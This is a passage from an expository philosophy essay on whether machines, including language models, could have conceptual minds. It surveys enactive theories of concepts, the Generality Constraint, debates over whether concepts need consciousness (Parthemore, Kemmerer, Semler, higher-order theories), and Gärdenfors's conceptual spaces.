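# Could artificial systems have conceptual minds? What enactive theories of concepts imply

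## What a conceptual mind is, and what makes a theory enactive

Concepts are the units that make up thoughts. Someone who thinks that flies are a nuisance uses the concepts FLY and NUISANCE (philosophers write concept names in capitals) and can use either again in other thoughts. Most cognitive scientists regard concepts as representations in the brain, physical items that carry meaning much as written words do. Enactive theories, which go back to a 1991 book, hold instead that a mind and the world it experiences arise together from an agent's activity in its surroundings, and that concepts are among the products of that activity.

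Which of these views is right affects what we should expect of machines. If concepts are internal symbols, there is no obvious reason a computer couldn't have them, but if they depend on bodily action or on being alive, a computer could become very capable without acquiring any.

### Thermostats, frogs and people

A household thermostat contains a part, in older models a strip of two metals, that changes with the room's temperature and switches the heating on when the room gets cold. The part's state carries information about temperature and has effects, but hardly anyone would say that the thermostat has the concept COLD. A frog is a harder case. It flicks out its tongue at small dark things that move across its view, which beside a pond are often flies. But it will also snap at a pellet tossed past it, and it will ignore a motionless fly. A person sitting in a room without flies in January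 can wonder where flies go in winter and decide that most of them probably die.

Only the person plainly has the concept FLY, because having a concept takes more than sorting things into kinds. Accuracy has little to do with it, since people mistake raisins for flies. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates this with speech sounds. English speakers hear a sharp difference between "r" and "l", so something in them sorts sounds into two kinds, but they need not have a representation of "r" that they can use in deliberate thinking. The encyclopedia defines a concept as a mental representation that refers to things in the world and serves as a recombinable element of deliberate conscious thought. This definition assumes two disputed points, that concepts are representations and that the thoughts in question are conscious. A thinner definition, which leaves both points open, is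 that a concept is a unit of thought that a thinker can reuse across contexts and combine with others, as RED recurs in "red car" and "red sky".

Parthemore (2014), in *Conceptual change and development on multiple time scales*, lists the marks of thought that has this structure. It is systematic, meaning that the same concept can appear in different thoughts, as FLY does in "the fly is on the lamp" and "a spider caught the fly". It is productive, in that a finite stock of concepts yields an unbounded number of thoughts. It is compositional, because simple concepts build complex ones, as DEAD and FLY build DEAD FLY. Its concepts are also about something and belong to an identifiable agent. The mark that most clearly separates the person from the frog is endogenous control, a phrase Parthemore takes from the philosopher Jesse Prinz. A thinker has endogenous control of a concept if she can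 bring it to mind herself, without a stimulus forcing it on her. The control has limits, since nobody can make FLY mean whatever she likes. Shea (2022), in *Concepts as plug & play devices*, observes that research on concepts has concentrated on categorisation, which starts with a stimulus, and argues that episodes that start with a thought are equally important. The person in January is having an episode that starts with a thought, whereas the frog snaps its tongue in response to something crossing its eye.

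A mind is conceptually structured if its thoughts consist of recombinable concepts that the thinker can call up and apply for itself, and anything with such a mind is a conceptual agent. In *Conceptualization for intended action*, Kaipainen, Hautamäki and Parthemore (2023) define a conceptual agent as any agent that can reason about its environment in a systematic and productive way. They treat conceptual agents as a subset of cognising agents, so a frog could have a mind of some kind without having concepts. The definition doesn't mention language, and a definition should leave open whether concepts depend on it. Parthemore thinks that infants who cannot yet talk, and some animals, clearly have conceptual abilities, while John McDowell and Donald Davidson are among the philosophers who tie concepts to language.

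### The Generality Constraint

The philosopher Gareth Evans gave the demand for recombination its standard form in 1982. According to his Generality Constraint, anyone who can think "a is F" and "b is G" can also think "a is G" and "b is F". Take someone who can think that the fly is asleep and that the frog is hungry. If her thoughts consist of the concepts FLY, FROG, ASLEEP and HUNGRY, she must also be able to think that the fly is hungry and that the frog is asleep, though she need not believe either or ever actually think it. If she could think only the original two thoughts, she would have two unstructured responses that an observer describes with four words, rather than four concepts.

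Evans meant this as a condition on theories of human thought, which should explain why the ability to have one thought brings the ability to have others. Later philosophers turned it into a test of whether a given creature has conceptual thought at all, which is the use that matters for animals and machines. The test needs a standard for how much recombination is enough. *The generality of particular thought* limits the requirement to a reasonable range of objects and properties. It criticizes two arguments for a strong version and offers a new argument for a weaker one. Some philosophers think a competent thinker must be able to think even absurd combinations, such as that Caesar is a prime number, although Evans restricted the constraint so that it doesn't require this. It would be odd to hold a machine to a stricter standard than people can meet.

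A system can easily produce sentences that appear to meet the constraint. A few lines of code can pair each of a thousand nouns with each of a thousand predicates and print a million sentences, but nobody would say the code had thought about any of them. The constraint is about what a thinker can think, so it presupposes a thinker. Producing recombined sentences is therefore only weak evidence that a system has concepts, even though being unable to recombine is good evidence that it lacks them.

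### Representations or abilities

Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, distinguish three views, on which a concept is a mental representation, an ability, or an abstract object such as the meaning of a word. The abstract view matters least for machines, because anyone who accepts it still has to explain what it takes for a thinker to grasp one of these meanings.

The case for representations is that they help explain reasoning. In Margolis and Laurence's example, Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, and these beliefs cause her to believe that Dave is taller than Ben. If the beliefs contain separate symbols for the people and for the relation, we can see how a physical process might take her from the premises to the conclusion, and why she could reason the same way about any other three people. The ability view denies that such symbols exist,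 or at least that they are concepts. Having the concept CAT might instead amount to being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Michael Dummett supported this view with a regress argument. If understanding a word meant having a corresponding mental item, that item would need a meaning too. Adding a further item to explain that meaning would only postpone the problem, so there is no advantage in positing a mental item behind the word in the first place.

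Defenders of representations reply that abilities alone do not explain productivity, and that the ability view explains little about how thinking gets from one step to the next. Both sides seem to have a point. Dummett's regress shows that a symbol needs something besides more symbols to give it meaning (philosophers call this grounding), but it does not show that there are no symbols.

Jerry Fodor's informational atomism is a fully representational theory of concepts. It holds that a simple concept such as GOLD is an inner symbol with no parts. Horsey (2006), in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, stresses that on this theory the symbol's content consists entirely in lawful relations between mind and world. Parthemore, who opposes the theory, points out that it implies an ancient Greek who had never heard of the periodic table had exactly the same concept of gold as a modern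 chemist. On Fodor's view, beliefs about gold play no part in making the concept what it is, so concepts cannot change.

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch studied concepts through experiments on how people classify things. She proposed that people rely on prototypes, sets of properties that members of a category typically have. A penguin cannot fly but shares enough properties with other birds to count as one. People classify such atypical cases more slowly and less accurately, a finding that has held up well. But prototypes cannot fully explain concepts, since children insist that a skunk is still a skunk even after it has come to look and behave like a cat. Many researchers now think that a concept gives access to several kinds of stored information, including prototypes.

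Prinz's proxytypes are representations too, but perceptual ones. A proxytype is a body of stored perceptual information that a thinker can call into working memory to stand in for a category, so thinking about walruses draws on the resources one would use to see or hear them. Prinz allows people to have different proxytypes for walruses as long as they agree about the animals' most conspicuous features, since they will then understand each other and act in similar ways around walruses.

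Parthemore (2011), in *Concepts enacted*, finds that most debates over theories of concepts are about whether concepts are representations or abilities, and concludes that both perspectives are necessary. On this view, concepts are representations when people reflect on them and abilities when people simply use them. This compromise is attractive, but it leaves unclear what to say about an agent that never reflects. It is also not settled enactive doctrine, since Kaipainen and colleagues, including Parthemore, describe their own approach as at heart non-representational.

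### Four claims about bodies and minds

Writers who stress the body in explaining concepts make at least four different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

The mildest claim is that the body causally shapes the concepts people have. Kaipainen and colleagues give the example of old units of length. An inch was the length of a finger joint, a foot was the length of a foot, and a fathom was the reach of outstretched arms. Creatures with different bodies would have come up with other units. Anyone can accept this claim, including Fodor, and it implies almost nothing about machines, because a computer can calculate in these units without having a human body.

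A stronger claim is that sensorimotor processes, meaning processes of sensing and moving, are part of the concept itself as well as its history. Prinz holds this view, as does the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who has argued that concepts are simulations of sensory and motor experience. Even on this view, everything required could happen inside the brain, as traces of earlier perception become active again. A machine would need internal states of the right perceptual kind, but it would not obviously need to be doing anything in the world while it thought.

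Other writers hold that cognition consists in interaction. On this view, an agent's exchange with its surroundings is part of its thinking, not just a cause of it. A robot is at least a candidate for such a mind, but a program that only receives and returns text looks like a poor one, unless exchanging text counts as the right sort of interaction.

The last claim is that mind requires life. On this view, a robot might sense, move and learn and still have no mind, because it does not have to keep itself in existence. This requirement does not follow from the claim that cognition consists in interaction, since robots interact too, so it needs a separate argument.

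Keeping the claims apart also makes it easier to see which claim a piece of evidence is relevant to. For example, experiments in which the word "kick" activates brain areas that control the foot are relevant to whether concepts have sensorimotor parts, but not to whether a mind must be alive.

### The branches of enactivism

The word "enactive" in its present sense comes from *The Embodied Mind* (1991), which Rosch wrote with the biologist Francisco Varela and the philosopher Evan Thompson. *Introduction* (Ward, Silverman and Villalobos 2017), a survey of the field, describes the book as a reaction against cognitivism, then the dominant approach. Cognitivism took the computer as its model and explained intelligence by inner states that represent the world and rules for manipulating them. Programs built on that model did well in narrow domains but badly at moving about and recognising things.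 The roboticist Rodney Brooks had meanwhile taken a different approach. His robot Herbert moved around laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, picking up empty drink cans and taking them to a bin. Instead of a central model of its surroundings, it had a set of simple subsystems that linked sensing to movement and could inhibit one another. Varela, Thompson and Rosch used Brooks's robots to illustrate enactive cognitive science, so machines were among its founding examples, but they were praising a way of explaining behaviour and did not claim that Herbert had a mind.

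The book's short definition is that perception consists in perceptually guided action, and that cognitive structures emerge from the recurring sensorimotor patterns that make such guidance possible. Thompson (2025), in *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds*, restates and defends the more ambitious idea behind this definition, which is that an agent's history of activity brings forth a mind and a world together. By "world" Thompson means what shows up for a creature as meaningful, some of it in the foreground and some in the background, and not the universe as physics describes it. Colour is a favourite example, because animals with different sensory and motor capacities live among different colours, and Thompson thinks those capacities help to constitute the colours. Alva Noë, another leading enactivist, long resisted this language and held that people make experience, not the world.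 In 2021 Noë moved part of the way towards Thompson's view, because acting in a situation changes the situation.

Ward and colleagues distinguish three branches of enactivism that have developed since 1991. One of them, autopoietic enactivism, grounds mind in the way living things produce and maintain themselves. Sucrose, for example, is food only in relation to an organism that can metabolise it, such as a bacterium. When the bacterium moves towards sucrose, it is already engaged in a simple form of sense-making, which means evaluating its surroundings as good or bad for its own continuation. On this view, the principles of mind are enriched versions of the principles of life. The branch's name is awkward because the word "autopoiesis" does not occur in *The Embodied Mind*, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* recommends speaking of variants of original enactivism instead.

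Sensorimotor enactivism, which Susan Hurley, Kevin O'Regan and Noë developed, is mainly a theory of perceptual experience. It centers on sensorimotor contingencies, the regular ways in which sensation changes as the perceiver moves. Someone looking at a tomato receives light only from the side facing her, yet she sees a whole tomato because she has a practical grasp of how the rest would come into view if she moved. Members of this branch disagree about the role of life in consciousness. Noë thinks that consciousness has preconditions that must come from the biological branch. O'Regan rejects the biological branch's theoretical apparatus and holds that a machine without biological life could perceive and be conscious.

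Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who defend radical enactivism, object to attributing content to mental states without justification. A mental state has content if it describes the world correctly or incorrectly. Their argument applies to the frog. Its evolutionary history doesn't determine whether its snap is about flies, food or small dark moving specks, because these went together throughout that history. So we can't conclude that the snap is about flies on the grounds that the mechanism evolved to catch them. Ward and colleagues give the same argument with tigers and striped predators. Hutto and Myin conclude that basic minds are directed at their surroundings without having content, and that content arises only with language and other shared practices. If they are right, the frog has a mind but is far from having the concept FLY.

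These disagreements make it hard to say what all enactivists share. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they all look to living systems to understand minds, and they think minds work quite unlike mechanisms driven by programs from outside. This describes the autopoietic branch well but not O'Regan's view. The phrase "from outside" could also mislead, since engineers do not write out a learning machine's behaviour line by line.

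None of the three branches began as a theory of concepts. Their best examples come from perception and skilled movement, and critics doubt that the approach extends to thinking about absent things, such as flies in January. An enactive theory of concepts has to explain that kind of thinking. Parthemore tries to do this by treating concepts as Varela and his colleagues treated perceived worlds, as something an agent continually brings forth by interacting with its environment. On this view, concepts are always changing, if only slightly, even when they seem fixed. A concept must be stable enough to apply in many contexts and flexible enough to adapt to each new one. The theory is enactive because it makes interaction part of what a concept is. Saying only that bodies influence thought would not make it enactive, and it can be enactive without requiring that anything with concepts be alive.

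### Language models and the question about artefacts

Language models are mostly what makes the subject urgent now. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, trained to predict text. Developers cut a huge body of writing into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and feed in a stretch of it. The network assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that did come next. The penalty is about 1.39 if that probability was a quarter and 0.69 if it was a half. The procedure shifts all the adjustable values slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this across the whole body of text. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science connects this with the distributional hypothesis, which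 holds that a word's meaning can be identified from the words that tend to occur near it alone. Developers usually then train the model further on sample conversations, human ratings of answers, or tasks whose results a computer can check. Many models also handle images, and some operate software tools and receive the results of what they do, which brings them closer to the enactive picture than a model that only predicts text.

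On most theories, two systems could behave in the same way while only one of them had concepts, so intelligent behaviour does not settle whether such a system is a conceptual agent. Margolis and Laurence report Daniel Dennett's example of a chess-playing computer. Saying that the computer thinks it should get its queen out early may make perfect sense and predict its moves, although nothing in the program represents that rule. Brooks similarly remarked that his robots seem to have central control only because an observer attributes it to them. Behaviour is still evidence, and for animals and infants we have little other evidence. The question about artefacts is therefore whether something people have built could have thoughts of its own, with parts that it can recombine, call to mind unprompted and apply for itself. A further question is whether it would have to act in a world, or be alive,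 to have such thoughts.

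## How theories of concepts and theories of consciousness constrain each other

Philosophers disagree about whether thinking with concepts, such as wondering in January where flies go in winter, requires consciousness. If it does, showing that a machine has concepts would mean showing that it is conscious, and there is no agreed test for that. If it doesn't, a machine might have a conceptual mind without any experience. The reverse question is whether a creature could be conscious without concepts, as many people suppose newborn babies are.

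"Consciousness" usually means phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience, or there being something it is like to be in a state. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished this from access consciousness, which a state has if its content is available for reasoning, memory and the like. Anyone with endogenous control of a concept can bring it to mind and reason with it, so concepts almost trivially go with access consciousness. Whether they need phenomenal consciousness is much less clear, and the rest of this section is about that question.

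### Four combinations

There are four possible positions on whether concepts need consciousness and whether consciousness needs concepts. *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts* (Parthemore and Whitby 2012) argues that each needs the other and calls them "two sides of one coin". David Rosenthal and Rocco Gennaro, who explain consciousness by thoughts about one's own mental states, hold that conscious states need concepts but that concepts can work unconsciously. *Are we ever aware of concepts?* (Kemmerer 2015) argues that concepts never reach consciousness, which fits best with the position that neither needs the other. It is hard to find anyone who holds that all concepts need consciousness but consciousness doesn't need concepts. Raffaele Rodogno comes nearest, arguing that certain concepts, such as RED and MORALLY WRONG, depend partly on experience.

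| Do concepts require consciousness? | Does consciousness require concepts? | Who holds this | What it implies for an unconscious machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Parthemore and Whitby | It has no concepts, and would need some to become conscious |
| Yes | No | Rodogno, in part, for concepts such as RED | It lacks at least those concepts, though a machine might be conscious without having any |
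| No | Yes | Rosenthal, Gennaro | It could have concepts, and might become conscious by applying them to its own states |
| No | No | Kemmerer, on the most natural reading | It could have concepts, and gaining more would not bring it closer to consciousness |

The last row needs a qualification, because Kemmerer's claim is about individual mental states and the table is about whole agents. Someone could consistently hold that concepts always operate unconsciously but exist only in creatures that have conscious experiences, perhaps because concepts are acquired from those experiences.

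### Mutual dependence

Parthemore and Whitby asked what an artefact would need to be a moral agent, one that people could properly hold responsible for its actions. Their conditions include having concepts, having a suitable body, being alive in some sense, being self-aware and being able to use signs. They argue that having concepts requires some level of consciousness, and that consciousness requires some level of conceptually structured thought. Their reason is that, however one defines consciousness, people implicitly assume that conscious thought is systematic, productive and compositional, and that the thinker has endogenous control of it.

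That assumption is plausible for thought, but a lot of consciousness isn't thought. A toothache is a conscious state, and it isn't obvious that having one requires concepts. Parthemore (2014), in *The Case for Protoconcepts*, narrows the claim by distinguishing consciousness from simple awareness, which on this account even single-celled organisms have. An animal that feels pain but has no concepts could then be called aware rather than conscious, which would make part of the disagreement about words. But an animal that feels pain is conscious in the phenomenal sense, so the thesis would need a further argument that no animal feels pain without having concepts.

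Parthemore supports the claim that there are no concepts without consciousness by pointing to other species. Some great apes, dolphins, crows and parrots plan ahead, make tools from whatever is available or take account of what others can see, and most people are willing to credit these animals with consciousness. This is reasonable evidence that concepts and consciousness occur together in animals. But both also occur with metabolism and a long evolutionary history, and features that always occur together in animals could occur separately in a machine.

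Parthemore and Whitby's thesis also looks circular, because it makes concepts and consciousness each necessary for the other. But they describe concepts by their systematicity, their compositionality and the thinker's control over them, not in terms of consciousness. If they had defined each in terms of the other, nobody could learn from the definitions what either was. Mutual necessity is not a problem in itself. For example, a straight-sided figure has three sides if and only if it has three angles.

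A harder problem is how concepts and experience could begin. If a baby needs concepts before it can have experience, and experience before it can acquire concepts, it seems that it could never have either. Parthemore and Morse (2010), in *Representations reclaimed*, reply that concepts and experience emerge together and that neither is primary. They compare the problem to that of the chicken and the egg. Something must have come first, but it need not have been a concept or an experience as we now understand them (Parthemore later proposed a small set of innate "protoconcepts" for this role). Acquiring a concept involves applying the concepts one already has, which may change in the process, so the causation is circular. They also describe a continuum from content closely tied to sensing and moving to symbolic content that is independent of context.

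This seems to solve the problem of origins, provided that both concepts and consciousness come in degrees. If a baby instead has a first moment of experience, the strict thesis implies that it gets its first concept at exactly that moment, which would be a strange coincidence. The thesis therefore fits better with the view that consciousness emerges gradually than with the view that a creature either has experience or doesn't. Parthemore and Morse are also more cautious than the slogan about the coin. They say that most, if not all, experience requires concepts, and vice versa.

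Applying the thesis to a machine creates a further circle. A robot that recombines symbols fluently has concepts only if it is conscious, and it is conscious only if it has concepts, so one needs independent evidence of at least one of them. Parthemore and Whitby face this problem when they consider LIDA, a software architecture. Its developers wrote that one might suspect a LIDA-based robot that also had a system for representing itself of being close to subjectively conscious. Parthemore and Whitby warn against confusing a model of something with the thing itself. They ask whether LIDA has a suitable body, whether it is alive and whether it is the right sort of conceptual agent, and find the answers unclear.

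### Higher-order thoughts and the newborn

Higher-order theories of consciousness start from the observation that anyone in a conscious mental state is aware, in some way, of being in it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science treats this as common sense. A driver deep in conversation who stops at a red light must have seen it, but she may have been unaware of seeing it. According to Rosenthal and Weisberg (2008), in *Higher-order theories of consciousness*, these theories explain the difference between conscious and unconscious states by appealing to further mental states, which represent a person as being in the conscious ones.

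In Rosenthal's version, the further state is a thought. If a footballer twists her ankle but doesn't notice until the final whistle, her pain is unconscious during the match. It becomes conscious when she has a suitable thought about it, roughly the thought that she is in pain. That thought includes a concept of herself and a concept of pain, or at least of some kind of bodily feeling. A creature with no concepts could not have such a thought, so none of its states would be conscious.

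The thought about the pain does not have to be conscious. If it did, the footballer would need another thought about that thought, and so on without end. The theory therefore implies that people use concepts unconsciously all the time, which distinguishes it from Parthemore and Whitby's view. It also makes consciousness depend on concepts only because it appeals to thoughts. As Carruthers and Gennaro (2026) explain in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some higher-order theorists appeal instead to a perception of one's own mental state. If perception doesn't require concepts, then on that version consciousness doesn't either.

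Newborn babies and many animals probably have no concept of a mental state. It seems to follow from Rosenthal's theory that they are never consciously in pain, which most people find unbelievable. Gennaro rejects the inference because he thinks it overstates what higher-order thoughts require. On his view, a baby might need only a rudimentary sense of itself and some way of thinking that this hurts. Peter Carruthers, who developed a higher-order theory independently of Rosenthal, has instead denied that it is a problem for the theory if it implies that animals aren't conscious.

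Carruthers's reply is consistent, but few people will accept it for babies. Gennaro's is more attractive, but it may rely on too weak a notion of a concept. If a baby can think "this hurts" only while something hurts, and can't think that something else hurts or that the pain has stopped, it fails the Generality Constraint and has something less than a concept. Nobody can consistently hold that a newborn's pain is conscious, that conscious pain requires a thought made of concepts, and that newborns have no concepts. Philosophers who think that concepts depend on language must hold that newborns have none, so if they also accept Rosenthal's theory, they have to deny that newborns consciously suffer.

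### McDowell and the grain of experience

In *Mind and World* (1994), John McDowell argues that experience must be conceptual if it is to justify beliefs. Suppose a woman sees a fly on the lamp and comes to believe that it is there. Her experience seems to give her a reason for the belief as well as causing it. McDowell thinks it can do so only if it stands in rational relations to the belief, as one judgement can support or contradict another. A sensory impact with no conceptual content could not stand in such relations. It would explain why she couldn't help forming the belief, and might excuse her if the belief were false, but it would not support the belief. McDowell complains, in a line Parthemore quotes, that the idea of such an impact "offers exculpations when we wanted justifications". He concludes that she must already use the concepts FLY and LAMP in seeing the fly on the lamp,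 as well as in believing that it is there.

The usual objection is that experience is too fine-grained for this. People with normal sight can tell apart hundreds of thousands of colours, perhaps millions, and it would be odd to say they have a separate concept for each. So when a woman looks at a painted door, she seems to experience a particular shade for which she has no concept. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* similarly assumes that the content of experience is fine-grained compared with any concepts we have.

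McDowell answers that a perceiver can think of a colour as "that shade" while she is looking at it, so she has a concept for every shade she can see, even though she can name very few. But concepts have to be reusable. McDowell requires only that the ability to think of the shade outlast the experience, even if briefly. If she could not pick the shade out from near matches a minute later, it is doubtful that she ever had a concept of it. McClelland and Bayne (2016), in *Concepts, contents, and consciousness*, make a related point about a colour scientist who forms a concept of one exact shade, which they call crimson237. She can think about crimson237 in its absence, but she can't recognise it just by looking, as she can recognise red, so having a concept of a shade is quite different from seeing it.

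José Luis Bermúdez thinks the argument from fineness of grain is in many ways a mistake, and argues instead from the order of explanation. On his account, the colour differences people can perceive explain which colour concepts they have, rather than the reverse. This seems the better argument, since it doesn't depend on how many concepts a person can form.

Neither argument shows that a creature without concepts could be conscious. At most they show that experience has some nonconceptual content, which may occur only in creatures that also have concepts. Parthemore holds a view of this kind, on which all of a conceptual agent's experience mixes conceptual and nonconceptual content. People waking from an anaesthetic may see for a few moments without making out any shapes. Parthemore thinks that even this experience has a little conceptual structure, because they are aware that they are seeing.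 But someone who has just woken might see before she is aware of seeing. Even so, refuting the claim that consciousness requires concepts would take a creature that had experience and had never had any concepts, and the best candidate is still the newborn.

### Whether concepts themselves are ever conscious

Kemmerer, who works on language and the brain, asks what a person is conscious of when she uses a concept. On what Kemmerer calls the liberal view, concepts and thoughts can be conscious in their own right, with their own feel. On the conservative view, only sensory, motor and emotional states are conscious. Someone thinking that flies die in winter may hear the words in her head or picture a dead fly on a windowsill. Conservatives hold that she experiences nothing more, and that the thought itself operates unconsciously.

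Kemmerer defends the conservative view partly by contrasting the specificity of experience with the generality of concepts. Anyone who sees a chair sees a particular chair from a particular place, whereas the concept CHAIR covers every chair from every angle, and it is hard to imagine what seeing a chair from no vantage point would be like. Kemmerer also cites cells in the anterior temporal lobes that respond to very different pictures of Jennifer Aniston. People with damage to these lobes can lose the ability to recognise famous faces while still consciously seeing them, so Kemmerer infers that the cells help with identification but add nothing to experience. Finally, someone in a tip-of-the-tongue state who can't remember the word "pterodactyl" may say to herself that it is a large flying dinosaur, imagine the creature and feel frustrated. Her concept is active throughout, but Kemmerer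 thinks her consciousness contains only the words, the image and the frustration.

McClelland and Bayne reply that these arguments mostly attack the claim that some conscious states are made of concepts alone, which liberals need not accept. An experience could represent the chair's shape as it looks from here and also represent it as a chair. They find the argument from brain damage puzzling. Damage to other visual areas can remove colour or motion from someone's experience while she still sees objects, and nobody concludes that colour was never part of visual experience. The generality of concepts doesn't seem to keep them out of experience either. People register whether a face looks trustworthy, or whether a scene is a forest or a beach, and some researchers think people can do this without experiencing the fine details. McClelland and Bayne don't consider this evidence conclusive, but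 they think it means conservatives can't simply assume that experience is always specific.

The reply about brain damage seems decisive. The tip-of-the-tongue case is stronger, because the person has no chair or face in front of her that the concept could be bound up with. A liberal can say that trying to recall "pterodactyl" feels different from trying to recall "metronome" even when the imagery is the same, but it is hard to check by introspection whether the imagery is the same.

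McClelland and Bayne also distinguish Kemmerer's radical conservatism, which holds that concepts are not conscious in any sense, from more moderate kinds. Prinz and the linguist Ray Jackendoff allow that thoughts can be conscious indirectly, through inner speech or imagery. McClelland and Bayne find the radical view hard to take seriously because it implies that people are not in any sense conscious of the thoughts they express.

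Kemmerer uses the conservative view to criticise two well-known theories of consciousness. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's version of global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to systems such as those for language, memory and planning. A sudden burst of widespread brain activity, starting about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, is supposed to be one sign of this. Dehaene writes freely about conscious thoughts. Kemmerer argues that if concepts are never conscious, Dehaene's signs of consciousness are probably too broad, because they may reflect the unconscious recognition of a bicycle as well as the conscious experience of its shape and colour.

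McClelland and Bayne point out that Dehaene's view may not follow from the theory. Carruthers, for example, argues that thoughts reach the workspace only if they are bound up with sensory content. One could also take the theory to explain only access consciousness, which moderate conservatives could accept but Kemmerer could not. On the natural reading, however, the workspace contains concepts and everything in it is phenomenally conscious, so the theory implies that we experience concepts.

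Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory equates consciousness with the way the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. Its measure, phi, is roughly how much of this structure would be lost if one divided the system at its weakest point. Tononi calls every element in the structure a "concept", even a mechanism that only detects light, so the word can mislead. But Tononi and Christof Koch also count a concept in the ordinary sense, the invariant concept of Jennifer Aniston's face, as part of the experience of watching her in a film. McClelland and Bayne suspect that the theory is committed to conscious concepts, because nothing in it limits high values of phi to the sensory parts of a system. On this theory, having recombinable concepts would not be enough to show that a machine was conscious, and one would have to examine how its parts affected one another.

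Kemmerer is more favourable to Prinz's theory, on which only sensory representations at an intermediate level of processing become conscious, and only when attention acts on them. This restriction excludes concepts from consciousness. McClelland and Bayne object that Prinz stipulates the restriction instead of explaining it, so even if concepts are never conscious, that would not be evidence for his theory. One could add the same stipulation to workspace theory.

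### Semler on moral concepts

If concepts don't require consciousness, an unconscious machine might have them. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that even moral concepts don't require phenomenal consciousness. Moral concepts look like a hard case because understanding what is wrong with cruelty can seem to require having felt something. For Semler, having a concept means, roughly, being able to use it appropriately and accurately, and may also involve meeting the Generality Constraint.

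Some concepts, such as SUBTRACTION, ATOM and EQUALITY, have no obvious connection with experience. Others are connected with experience but don't require it. Someone who has never touched sandpaper can know that it is rough, and so can have the concept SANDPAPER. PAIN is more difficult, but Semler notes that we also have a third-personal concept of pain, which we use to think about other people's pain. An agent that had never felt anything could know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. It would lack only the knowledge of what pain feels like. Semler thinks the agent would still know enough to understand its obligations, and adds that nobody possesses any concept completely.

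Rodogno's opposing argument, as Semler reports it, uses the example of a blind woman with a device that identifies the frequency of the light coming from anything she touches. She could draw most of the inferences about colour that sighted people draw, but Rodogno thinks she could not grasp the connections between colours and moods, because these depend on how the colours look. In the same way, someone without moral emotions would fail to grasp part of what MORALLY WRONG means. Semler replies that this sets the standard too high. The blind woman can learn that blue calms people, and she might work out from red's association with fire and blood that it suggests anger. Semler also appeals to Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who knows all the physical facts but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. According to Semler, most philosophers who discuss the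 case assume that Mary has the concept RED before she sees the colour.

Semler seems right that neither woman lacks the concept RED altogether. But both women are conscious, so their cases don't show that a being with no experience could have concepts. For such beings, Semler relies on imagined cases, such as a robot built to be a moral agent and the philosophical zombie, a creature that functions exactly as a human does but experiences nothing. A zombie would use words and draw inferences just as we do, so it has concepts if having them is only a matter of using them well, which Parthemore and Whitby deny. Semler openly adopts an account of concept possession that leaves out phenomenal consciousness. Semler therefore shows that the position is coherent and challenges opponents to say what the zombie is missing, but doesn't prove them wrong. Semler also doesn't claim that existing AI systems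 have concepts.

### A machine that wonders about flies

Imagine a machine that does what the person in January does. Its cameras and microphones are off, and it begins, unprompted, to consider where flies go in winter. It combines FLY, WINTER and DIE in ways that are new to it, and its conclusion is available to its memory, planning and speech. It has no sensations, emotions, mental images or inner speech, and it never represents its own states.

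If having a concept is a matter of using it well, as Semler holds, the machine has concepts. If concepts and consciousness also depend on each other, the machine is conscious. But higher-order thought theory implies that it isn't, because the machine has no thoughts about its own states. Prinz's theory implies the same, because the machine has no sensory states for attention to act on. Anyone who accepts mutual dependence and either of these theories must therefore deny that the machine has concepts, and so deny that using a concept well is enough for having it. Parthemore and Whitby could easily do this by saying that the machine isn't alive.

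If we read workspace theory as an account of phenomenal consciousness, it implies that the machine is conscious, because the machine's conclusion is available throughout the system, whereas higher-order thought theory implies that the machine isn't conscious. On the same reading, workspace theory is also incompatible with Kemmerer's view, because the machine's workspace contains only a conceptual thought. Semler's account fits easily with either Kemmerer's view or higher-order thought theory. Someone who combined it with either one would say that the machine has concepts but experiences nothing.

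We can know that two theories conflict without knowing which one to drop. Kemmerer argues that concepts are never conscious and that workspace theory is therefore mistaken. A workspace theorist can start from the theory and conclude, just as validly, that some concepts are conscious. McClelland and Bayne recommend adjusting both one's theory of consciousness and one's view of what can be conscious until they fit. They accept that people who start with different convictions may still disagree.

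## Concepts as regions of a space that an agent reshapes by acting

The claim that concepts and consciousness depend on each other is part of Parthemore's larger theory of what concepts are and how agents acquire them. The theory builds on the work of the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who in *Representing actions and functional properties in conceptual spaces* describes a concept as a region of a space in which nearness stands for similarity. Parthemore adds an agent whose actions create the space and keep changing it. The theory's implications for machines depend on what such an agent has to be like.

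### Similarity as distance

A conceptual space consists of quality dimensions, the respects in which people judge things to be alike or different, such as weight, pitch or brightness. Each dimension has a shape. Weight is a line that starts at zero. Colour has three dimensions. Hue is a circle that runs from red through yellow, green and blue back to red, saturation runs from grey to the most intense colours, and brightness runs from white to black. Every shade is a point in this space, and the closer two points are, the more alike the shades look.

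Gärdenfors thinks that some dimensions, such as pitch, are probably innate and that people learn others. Young children can easily see that two squares differ but have trouble telling whether they differ in size or brightness, as if they had not yet learned to separate the two dimensions. Physics has added dimensions that nobody perceives, such as mass, which Newton distinguished from weight.

A concept is a region of the space. Gärdenfors proposes that natural concepts, roughly those people can learn without a verbal definition, are convex. A region is convex if every point between two of its points also belongs to it. So if two shades are both red, so is every shade between them. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for green things examined before a certain date and blue things otherwise. Grue doesn't correspond to a convex region of the ordinary space, so it isn't a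 natural concept.

Some evidence supports the proposal. Gärdenfors cites studies of colour words in Swedish, Polish, Spanish and American English, and a 1961 study of American vowels. Two frequencies that the mouth and throat amplify are generally enough to identify a vowel, so one can plot each spoken vowel as a point on a graph. The examples that listeners reliably recognised as the same vowel filled convex regions of the graph.

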